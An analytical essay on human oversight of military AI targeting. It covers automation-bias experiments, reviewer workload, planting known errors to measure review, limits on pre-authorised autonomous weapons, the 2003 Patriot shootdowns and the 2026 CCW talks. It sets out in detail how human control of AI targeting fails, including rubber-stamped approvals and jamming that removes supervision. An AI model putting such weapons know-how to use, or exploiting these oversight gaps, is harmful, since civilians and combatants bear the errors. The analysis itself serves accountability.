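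Testing whether a model recognises protective emblems would not make most civilians safer, because homes, schools and many clinics carry none. A developer under pressure to pass the test could produce a model that is excellent at recognising red crosses but no better at anything else. Testers should therefore also measure how often the model wrongly recommends attacking unmarked civilian sites.

### Who is left to test

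All of this needs staff, but in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader). The office approves test plans for major weapons programmes and judges whether the results are good enough. According to Liang, the 2027 budget request proposed cutting its funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee's bill, however, would make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous and AI systems work as expected against adaptive enemies.

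Shoker and Dorsey report that the Civilian Protection Center, a separate body with expertise on how a strike will affect people nearby, shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025. Hegseth has also ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's legal corps.

Smaller offices can sometimes do the same work with better tools, and automated testing will help with software. It will help less with the decisions that the directive reserves for the test office, such as which changes to a fielded weapon need more testing. The office has to decide this again for every update, and the new command is meant to make updates more frequent.

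## Reviewing a recommendation before a strike

Testing never removes every error from a targeting system, and armed forces rely on people to catch the rest before a strike. A reviewer's approval helps meet the legal duty to verify a target only if the reviewer had a real chance of discovering that the recommendation was wrong and had the power to stop the strike.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose software recommends attacking a two-storey building as a command post, with 94% confidence. The reviewer needs to see the source and date of all the evidence for that figure. The file might combine a satellite image from this morning with a radio intercept from nine days ago and a database entry from 2019. Those items show that the building is still standing, but not that anyone still commands troops from it. If the screen shows only the score and the image, the reviewer may think all the evidence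 is a few hours old.

The reviewer also needs evidence beyond what the system used, such as a new drone pass or a call to a liaison officer who knows which schools have reopened. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, proposes that the legal officer ask before each strike whether the target is lawful "on the verification we hold, independent of the AI".

Finding and reading that evidence takes time. The same article describes a hypothetical commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike, with 30 seconds for the legal officer's advice. An allied intelligence cell, whose members the commander has never met, has spent 16 hours building the file. Nobody can recheck 16 hours of surveillance in 90 seconds. Israeli officers reportedly spent only 20 seconds on some recommendations in Gaza, though Israel disputes that figure. Commanders have always relied on other people's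 checks and may do so here, but the intelligence cell must then do the verification, and the commander needs to know what that involved.

The article ends by telling officers, "You can say no." Whether they really can depends on how a refusal is handled. If a headquarters compares teams by how many targets they approve, or demands a written explanation only for refusals, approval becomes the easier choice. Refusals also need to stay in the target's file so that later reviewers see them. Suppose that each team wrongly approves 40% of the bad recommendations it sees, and that the teams' errors are independent. If staff can take a refused target to a second team without mentioning the objection, a bad recommendation has a 64% chance of being approved by one team or the other. If time runs out before the reviewer has decided, the default has to be no strike. Warnings also have to reach someone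 who will act on them, since people reportedly ignored alerts before the strike on the school in Minab.

### Experiments on automation bias

Reviewers who have all of this may still defer to the software. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, list deference, confirmation bias and loss of skill among the reasons why human control can exist only in name. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can lead people to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission).

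*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the usual reference point, reports a 2022 experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised the source of the advice, whether it was correct, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. People who knew a little about AI were more prone to automation bias than those who knew a lot, much as beginners in other fields tend to be overconfident. The bias therefore did not simply fall as knowledge of AI increased.

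In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), describes the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages cover all such trials, including those where the advice was correct. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The adjusted rates are more useful here because they estimate how often bad advice changes someone's mind.

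The reason the cadets did better is unclear. They knew more about AI, but they also took the test three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. They were also better at the task itself. In practice they were right 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the civilians, which is little better than guessing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to civilians. This difference suggests good judgement by the cadets. Telling trained reviewers how well each system has performed in tests might therefore help them decide how far to rely on it.

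Both groups also failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which the researchers count as algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of software. This figure probably overstates the distrust. The number of trials in the analysis nearly equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. But distrust can be deadly, as it was in 1988 when, according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot the plane down.

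Other experiments have found much larger effects. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulations in which a robot gave random advice after participants had identified a target. The advice cut their accuracy by about 20%. Participants were less willing to reverse their decision after identifying a civilian than after identifying an enemy. This is mildly reassuring, but it depends on people having formed their own view first, and in a targeting cell the file arrives already marked as a probable target.

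Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review from October 2026, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

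A general warning that AI makes mistakes may do little while people are using it. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of dark and light cells. When a simulated AI gave wrong advice, people who received it misclassified 35% of the images, or 32% if they had been warned. People without the AI misclassified 4% of the same images. The warning made more difference in the second phase, where error rates were 24% without the warning and 15% with it.

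### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

In these experiments, the researchers know the right answer and decide at random who gets bad advice, so they can tell that the advice caused the errors. An investigator of real strikes can rarely do that. But the error rates in an experiment are specific to its task, and the West Point task differs from targeting in almost every way that might affect them.

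| | West Point experiment | Targeting cell |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each case | 7 or 10 seconds | Seconds to days |
| Wrong advice | About half | Probably a small share |
| Other evidence | None | Other sensors, databases and colleagues |
| Length of work | About 12 minutes | Long shifts, often for weeks |
| Pressure | A few bonus points for taking part | Superiors who want targets, and lives at risk |

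Some of these differences should make real reviewers more careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. The four all used experts on tasks from their own work. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer and wanted to finish quickly. The few that combined experts with realistic tasks found much weaker bias.

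Other differences could make reviewers worse. Errors are harder to notice when they are rare, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones, and notes that automation bias was implicated in the 2003 incidents in which US Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes a simulated search for undersea threats in which software that pointed out possible targets did not improve detection when participants were alert. As participants tired, their detection with the software held up, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

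The West Point experiment could not measure errors of omission. These may be the more dangerous kind in targeting, because a reviewer may take the absence of a warning about a school as evidence that there is no school. It would therefore be a mistake to use 8.3%, or any other laboratory figure, as the error rate of a real targeting cell. The experiments show that human review of a recommendation guarantees very little, and that a force has to measure how its own reviewers perform.

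### The arithmetic of workload

Suppose software produces 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours, about the number of targets US forces hit on the first day of the Iran campaign. If ten review teams are on duty at all times, each team can spend an average of 14.4 minutes on a recommendation. Covering the full day in eight-hour shifts takes 30 teams.

The average assumes a steady flow of work with no breaks or handovers. If half of the recommendations arrive within six hours, the teams have 7.2 minutes for each of those. To give every recommendation a full hour, a headquarters would need about 42 teams on duty at once.

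Suppose 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors let 20 through, and reviewers who catch 20% let 40 through. Over ten days at the same pace, the totals would be 200 and 400. In both cases, the records would include a person's approval for every strike.

A headquarters can't tell how well its reviewers catch errors from the number of recommendations they refuse. If they refuse ten in a day, the software may have made ten errors and the reviewers caught them all, or it may have made 50 and they caught a fifth. A commander who sees few refusals can easily conclude that the software makes few errors when the reviewers don't have time to check its recommendations.

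Giving each recommendation the same time is also wasteful. Ten teams have 14,400 minutes between them in a day. If 800 of 1,000 recommendations concern military equipment in open country and need five minutes each, the teams have 52 minutes for each of the other 200. Staff should sort the recommendations by how much harm a mistake would do. If they sort by the system's confidence, the errors with the highest confidence scores will get the shortest reviews.

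### Ways to improve and measure review

Requiring two independent sources is the best protection against bad data, but a second source may not exist or may arrive after the target has gone. The Cove article also suggests requiring a second person's approval for strikes above a set level of risk. If two reviewers each independently catch 60% of 50 errors, eight get through, but if they read the same file and make the same mistakes, 20 do.

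A headquarters can also require reviewers to write down their reasons, which slows approval and leaves a record for any later investigation. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that designs that make people think critically and check independently do most to reduce automation bias, while explanations from the system can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or demanding to follow. The reasons should therefore come from the reviewer. Reviewers may start to paste in the same sentence every time, and CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns more generally that judgement may become procedural. Specific questions are harder to answer by rote. For example, the headquarters could ask what would have shown that the building was civilian, and where the reviewer looked for it.

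A headquarters could also hide the system's score until the reviewer has recorded a view. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a test with fingerprint examiners, who normally receive a list of possible matches with the most similar first. The researchers shuffled the list, and the examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top. Hiding the score takes almost no effort, but the reviewer still knows that the system flagged the target. The headquarters could remove that clue by mixing in cases that the system did not flag. If it added 250 such cases to the 1,000, the time available for each would fall from 14.4 minutes to 11.5.

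Hiding the score seems to conflict with another proposal in the Cove article, in which the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the data source, and the commander acknowledges each one. The two proposals can work together if the reviewer judges the evidence before the commander hears the score. A disagreement between the reviewer and the system would then be useful to the commander.

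Planting known errors is the only one of these methods that measures how well the review works. Staff add realistic but false recommendations to the queue and count how many the reviewers reject. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags. The software must prevent a planted target from reaching a weapon, even if every reviewer approves it.

The test needs enough planted errors to estimate the reviewers' catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the interval narrows to between 50% and 70%. At two planted errors per team per day, ten teams would reach 100 in five days. The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If reviewers with a 60% catch rate have refused 30 recommendations that really were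 wrong, there were probably about 50 wrong recommendations in total, and the reviewers approved about 20 of them.

Planting errors to test reviewers works only if the errors resemble real ones. An outdated entry for a building that has since become a clinic is a fair test, but a tank in a car park is too easy. Reviewers may also behave differently if they can guess which cases are tests, although knowing that the queue contains some tests may keep them alert.

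The crudest remedy is to limit the number of recommendations. If a headquarters halves the flow to 500 a day, ten teams have 28.8 minutes for each, and the number of wrong ones falls to 25. If the extra time raises the catch rate from 20% to 60%, ten errors get through instead of 40, but if it makes no difference, 20 get through. The headquarters could measure the actual catch rate by planting errors. A limit could make the force miss a fleeting target, so it suits buildings better than missile launchers. Commanders would have to make sure staff did not start describing ordinary buildings as urgent.

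If a headquarters could adopt only one of these methods at first, planting errors would be the best choice, because it would show whether the others were worth adopting. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends training, design and organisational processes as remedies, and a force needs a measure of this kind to know whether its own training or screen design has worked.

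### The case for speed and the reply in Congress

The military has good reasons to want faster targeting. Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in May 2026 that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command had fallen from weeks to hours. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says in a clip broadcast by Democracy Now! that AI tools sift vast amounts of data for leaders in seconds.

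Speed can also protect civilians. A force that finds a rocket launcher ten minutes sooner may destroy it before it fires on a town. A commander who can plan a strike in minutes can wait until a lorry has left the market and still hit it on the open road. If software sorts the routine evidence, staff have more time for the doubtful cases. These benefits are plausible, but the figures above measure time and staffing, so they don't show whether fewer civilians died.

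Commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* distinguish AI that supports the targeting process from AI that controls it. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* defends current practice on similar grounds, pointing out that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders make the final decision. This defense identifies who takes part but not how much time they have or how many errors they catch.

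In reply, witnesses at the hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, Oliverio reported. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held the hearing on 16 September 2026. The five witnesses included staff of Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The workload example supports their warning. An approval looks the same whether reviewers catch 20% or 60% of the errors, so approval alone is not evidence of control.

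Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that faster decisions have military value but argues that automation bias is strongest when speed matters most. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) asks states for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". A moratorium would prevent the errors that reviewers now miss. It would also remove any protection the software gives civilians, unless states read "basis" narrowly enough to allow tools that only check a target against other information.

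The arguments for speed and for control conflict less than they seem to, because software saves time mostly in preparing targets. If preparing a file used to take five hours of staff work and now takes one, the headquarters can use the other four hours to prepare four more targets or to check the first one properly. For most fixed targets, taking the time to check has little military downside. For a launcher that is about to fire, staff have to do the checking beforehand, for instance by finding out which nearby buildings people still live in.

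## Authorising a system to engage in advance

In a pre-authorised engagement, the system attacks under limits that a person set earlier. Nobody approves the individual target, so no reviewer can stop a bad strike between the recommendation and the attack. The last human decision is to activate the weapon, which may happen seconds or hours before it fires.

### What a commander judges at activation

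A commander who activates an autonomous weapon chooses a target profile rather than looking at each target before the attack, as a pilot can. The profile is the set of sensor readings that will trigger an attack, such as a shape, a heat pattern or a radar signal. The ICRC concludes that the commander must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. That judgement must cover reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and the strike.

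Nobody can list every vehicle that might come down a road, so this standard is workable only if the limits make all possible strikes similar. For example, if enemy radars are the only objects in the area that could match the profile, one judgement about radars covers every possible strike. The ICRC itself says that the assessment is possible only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings.

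States have drafted a list of such constraints through an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) proposed limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It also proposed that states ensure a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, for instance by learning during the mission. Without that rule, a weapon could change the other limits after the mission began.

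A commander also needs to estimate how many civilians will be present and decide what the weapon should do if conditions change or it loses contact. How much these limits matter depends on the setting. Some warships carry a radar-guided gun, such as the American Phalanx, that can fire on an incoming missile without waiting for an order, because a person might react too late. A loitering weapon circles over an area until it detects a target, then dives on it.

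| Limit | Gun defending a ship from missiles | Loitering weapon over a road |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Fast objects heading for the ship; few civilian objects look similar | Lorry-mounted rocket launchers; many civilian lorries look similar |
| Area | A few kilometres around the ship | Several kilometres of road |
| Duration | Switched on under threat; each engagement lasts seconds | Hours |
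| Number of engagements | As many as there are missiles | One per warhead |
| Expected civilian presence | Usually none, and the crew can warn others away | Varies by the hour |
| Changed conditions | The crew can see the surroundings and hold fire | The weapon must detect the change, or an operator must be watching |
| Lost contact | Unlikely, as the operator is on board | Likely if the enemy jams the link |

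Most current use of autonomous weapons resembles that of the ship's gun. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and nearly always with an operator who can intervene. Errors can still happen in this setting. In 1996 the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members survived.

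The cap on the number of engagements needs particular care over the road. It does not prevent the first mistake, but it stops a fault from repeating. Twenty weapons with the same software could all attack the same kind of civilian lorry before anyone heard about the first attack. If the order allows one attack and requires a person to examine the result before another is allowed, the fault can cause at most one wrongful attack.

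Losing contact with the weapon is a harder problem, because armies want autonomy partly to get round jamming. Much of that advantage is lost if the weapon stops attacking whenever its link fails, but if it carries on, the enemy can remove supervision by jamming the link. Before activation, the commander should therefore consider whether the mission would be acceptable with no supervision at all. If it would not, the weapon has to stop attacking when the link fails, even though the enemy can then end the mission by jamming.

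### The risk to lorries on the road

Suppose four civilian vehicles that resemble the target pass each hour for three hours, and the weapon has a 0.5% chance of wrongly attacking each one. Twelve vehicles pass in all. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is

1 − 0.995¹² ≈ 0.058, or about 6%

If the commander chooses a road with half the traffic and halves the time, only three such vehicles pass and the chance falls to about 1.5%. The risk falls to a quarter because the number of vehicles is the traffic multiplied by the time.

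A commander who authorises one mission may find a 6% risk of a wrongful attack tolerable. But over a hundred missions under the first limits, the expected number of wrongful attacks is six, and the chance of none is about 0.2%. Whoever approves the weapon for regular use should consider the total for the campaign, because no single mission commander will see it.

Halving the traffic is more valuable than halving the time, because it reduces the chance of a wrongful attack without reducing the chance of a lawful one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a launcher will use the road during the three hours, with every moment equally likely, and that the weapon would recognise it nine times in ten. The chance of a lawful attack is then about 27%, or 4.6 times the chance of a wrongful one. Halving the time roughly halves both chances, so the ratio stays the same. Halving the traffic leaves the chance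 of a lawful attack at 27% and doubles the ratio to about nine to one. The commander can also improve the ratio by getting better intelligence on when the launcher will move. If the intelligence is poor and the chance of a launcher is only 3%, then with the original traffic the weapon is about twice as likely to attack a civilian vehicle as a launcher.

The 0.5% rate also needs supporting evidence. Testers would need about 600 trials on vehicles that resemble the target, without one wrongful attack, to show at 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.5%. After only 100 clean trials, the true rate could still be about 3%, and at that rate the chance of a wrongful attack on a three-hour mission would be 31%.

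Traffic estimates can be just as wrong. If the mission falls on a market day and 20 vehicles resembling the target pass each hour, the chance of a wrongful attack rises to 26%. Limiting the number of such vehicles the weapon encounters would control this risk better than limiting its hours. If the weapon ended its mission after six of them, the chance would stay at or below 3% whatever the traffic, provided the weapon could count them reliably.

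These figures are unreliable if the errors are not independent. A system with an average error rate of 0.5% might still attack one model of crane lorry every time it encounters one. If a depot beside the road owns several of these lorries, a wrongful attack is almost certain.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. These incidents show how several limits can fail together.

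On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew. The British defence ministry's board of inquiry found that the battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado also failed to answer the battery's identification signal, probably because of a power fault in its equipment.

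The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the full picture of the airspace that might have shown a friendly aircraft coming in to land. A person made the final decision, but had little information beyond a screen that showed a missile.

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre relates in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the system was in its automatic firing mode, so the crew had in effect authorised an engagement without realising it, and the system fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

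The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles during the Iraq campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The operating procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have made that error about four times, compared with nine engagements of real missiles.

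Advance authority therefore suits missile defence only while the surrounding airspace contains almost nothing but incoming missiles. Both aircraft were military, so these were not attacks on civilians, but an airliner that met the same criteria would have been in the same danger.

### Whether activation can satisfy the duty to cancel

Once a weapon is circling out of contact, no one can carry out the Article 57 duty to cancel or suspend an attack when the facts change. Lawyers disagree about whether careful limits set at activation are enough.

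The case for accepting weapons that cannot be recalled after launch starts with artillery. A gunner cannot call back a shell, and nobody thinks that every shell breaks Article 57. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only when a problem "becomes apparent", which implies that somebody has learned of it, and the treaty does not expressly require anyone to keep watching. Precautions also have to be feasible, and supervising a weapon under heavy jamming may not be.

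Some states read the law as allowing a human to authorise a system to engage in advance. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the expert group's meeting on 4 September 2026, Turkey said that references to human control do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, also said that the group's text allows autonomous functions within parameters that a human authorised earlier. The December draft gives this reading some support, because it asks for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction. A weapon that nobody can recall could satisfy that wording by destroying itself at the end of the mission.

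The comparison with a shell weakens as the delay before impact grows. Suppose that in any hour there is a 5% chance of an event that would oblige a commander to cancel the attack, such as families starting to flee along the road. The chance of such an event before impact is less than 0.1% for a shell that flies for one minute and 14% for a weapon that circles for three hours. Unlike the gunner, who can reasonably assume that the facts will hold, the commander of the loitering weapon knows that they may well change.

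The word "apparent" also creates a perverse incentive, because if the duty applies only to what a person knows, an army could avoid it by buying weapons that send no data back. The duty to choose means of attack that minimise civilian harm should prevent this. An army needs a military reason to choose a version without a data link when a suitable version with a working one is available.

How the law applies depends largely on when the attack takes place. If the whole three-hour mission is one attack, the duty to cancel lasts for three hours, and a commander who goes off duty after activation leaves nobody to fulfil that duty. If each dive on a vehicle is a separate attack, the people who "plan or decide upon" it made their decision before they knew that the vehicle existed. The treaty does not settle which reading is correct, and both are hard to reconcile with the view that activation ends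 the commander's responsibilities.

The better answer is that precautions at activation can be sufficient, but only in the narrow range of cases that meet three conditions. The period must be short compared with how fast the relevant facts change. The weapon must detect any change that would oblige a person to cancel the attack, and stop when it does. The force must have used any supervision that was feasible. The ship's gun can meet all three conditions, but the weapon over the road meets them only if the road is closed to civilians or someone is watching it.

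### The ICRC's proposed prohibitions and limits

The ICRC wants new treaty rules partly because existing law leaves such arguments open. It proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose functioning and effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It does not want to ban every autonomous weapon, as one of its officials stressed to Al-Monitor (2026).

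ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty language for the ban on targeting people. It would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that otherwise represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. A weapon that targets tanks would remain legal under this rule, even though tanks have crews, because its target profile represents the tank.

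The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It might kill civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Using it might also breach the ban on denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC adds that police forces, criminals and terrorists could acquire such weapons.

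The need to protect soldiers who surrender makes the case for the ban stronger than it would be on civilian casualties alone. An opponent could point to a trench on an active front line, where there may be no civilians for miles. But a soldier there can drop his rifle in a second, and there is little evidence that software can reliably recognise that he has done so.

The ICRC would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships, and to situations where civilians and civilian objects are not present. It would also limit the duration, area and scale of their use, and require effective human supervision with the ability to intervene in time. Its working paper uses the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service to explain the limit on targets. An attack on the bus may be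 lawful when the commander activates the weapon but unlawful by the time the weapon strikes. A warship is much less likely to change its status in between.

The weapon over the road shows how strict the combined limits are. A rocket launcher is a military objective by nature, so the target would be allowed, but the civilian lorries would rule out the location. The force would have to close the road, find an empty one, or have a person approve each target. For some forces that would mean letting launchers escape, which may then fire at a town. The ICRC's rule would spare people on the road but bring some added risk to people elsewhere, and nobody has good figures for either group.

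The December draft under negotiation would have confined autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". By July 2026 the expert group's draft report no longer contained the limit on targets, and the ICRC asked states to restore it.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood its description of these weapons. Whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A particular formation that the attackers have picked out counts as a specific group of targets, but a class of objects from which the system makes its own selection does not. The Pentagon draws nearly the same distinction between six tanks on a road and any tank of that model in a valley. The capability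 test is broader than the American approach, under which a drone that can run a whole mission by itself may still count as semi-autonomous if its operator makes the final decision.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, shows how far apart states remained. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, and said autonomous weapons could make it easier to comply with the law. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and changes, and said another mandate for discussion alone would resolve nothing. Britain and China supported further work within the Convention but did not back a negotiating mandate as explicitly as Austria did.

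The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number of supporters at 98, although the legal news service JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. A majority was not enough because the Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal.

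The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers the technology. Israel also opposes binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Supporters of a treaty replied that states had not written the laws of war with automated targeting decisions in mind.

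The most detailed account of the bargaining, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), is by a campaigner for a treaty. It describes how the text weakened from draft to draft. On Friday afternoon, delegates were discussing negotiations on a "framework protocol". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

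The resulting two-year mandate has the expert group meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a release in which the Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

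The new mandate is some progress, because it calls for an instrument and the earlier one called only for elements of one. But the countries that blocked a treaty mandate this time can also block a binding protocol in 2028. For missions before then, the limits on advance authority still come from existing law and national policy.

Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the Convention. States negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions this way after talks inside the Convention had disappointed them. The United States and Russia joined neither ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter and be agreed sooner, but it would not bind those two countries unless they joined it.

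### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's objection

Suppliers can also try to set limits through their contracts. Anthropic tried to rule out fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on use for "all lawful purposes", and the dispute led to a break between them in early 2026.

In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced AI models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that supplying them for that purpose would endanger American troops and civilians. He did not oppose such weapons on principle, and accepted that they might prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

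The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a private supplier dictating operational decisions, because in its view the law and the government's own policies determine how the armed forces fight. A commander also needs to know that software will not become unavailable during an operation because the supplier disapproves of how the force is using it.

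If the Pentagon had no such plans, the clause on weapons would have restricted it little at the time. But "all lawful purposes" covers more than current plans. US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite that policy without asking a supplier. The disagreement was therefore also about future uses and who would decide when the models were reliable enough.

The Pentagon has the stronger argument about authority. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and an army whose suppliers each imposed their own rules of engagement would be hard to command. Anthropic's claim about reliability differs because testing can settle it. The developer of a model often knows more than its customer about how the model fails. A department that disagrees could publish the error rate it requires and show that the model meets it for a stated target class and setting.

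OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. Under the terms it published, the Pentagon will not use its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This gives the Pentagon the final say, since the restriction is only as strict as the policy it refers to. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement but does not require a person to approve each target. OpenAI also cited the technical safeguard that its models run only in the cloud, so a weapon that has lost contact, like the one over the road, cannot use them. However, a model in a data centre could still choose the target profile and the area before launch.

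A contract limit also binds only the customer of the company that insists on it, and the Pentagon moved Maven to other companies' models.

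## Investigating a strike afterwards: Minab, Gaza and Somalia

Some strikes will hit the wrong people, whether a person approved the target or a weapon selected it under limits set earlier. An investigator then has to find out what the attackers knew, what they could have checked, and which step failed. This depends on records the force began keeping before the strike.

### The records an investigator needs

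Suppose a bomb destroys a house that software had recommended as a command post, and the dead turn out to be a family.

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Each piece of data, with the date of collection | Whether the file was out of date |
| Software and model version, settings and cut-off | Whether testers had approved this version for this use |
| The recommendation, its score and any alerts | Whether the system proposed the target, ranked it or warned about it |
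| Who opened the file, and for how long | Whether anyone had time to check the evidence |
| Every change, with its author and reason | Who corrected or overrode something |
| The approval and the orders in force | Who accepted the remaining doubt, and under what limits |
| Weapon data and video | Whether the weapon hit its aim point |

If the bomb hit its aim point, the mistake was in the target file or the approval of the strike, and more accurate weapon guidance would not have saved the family.

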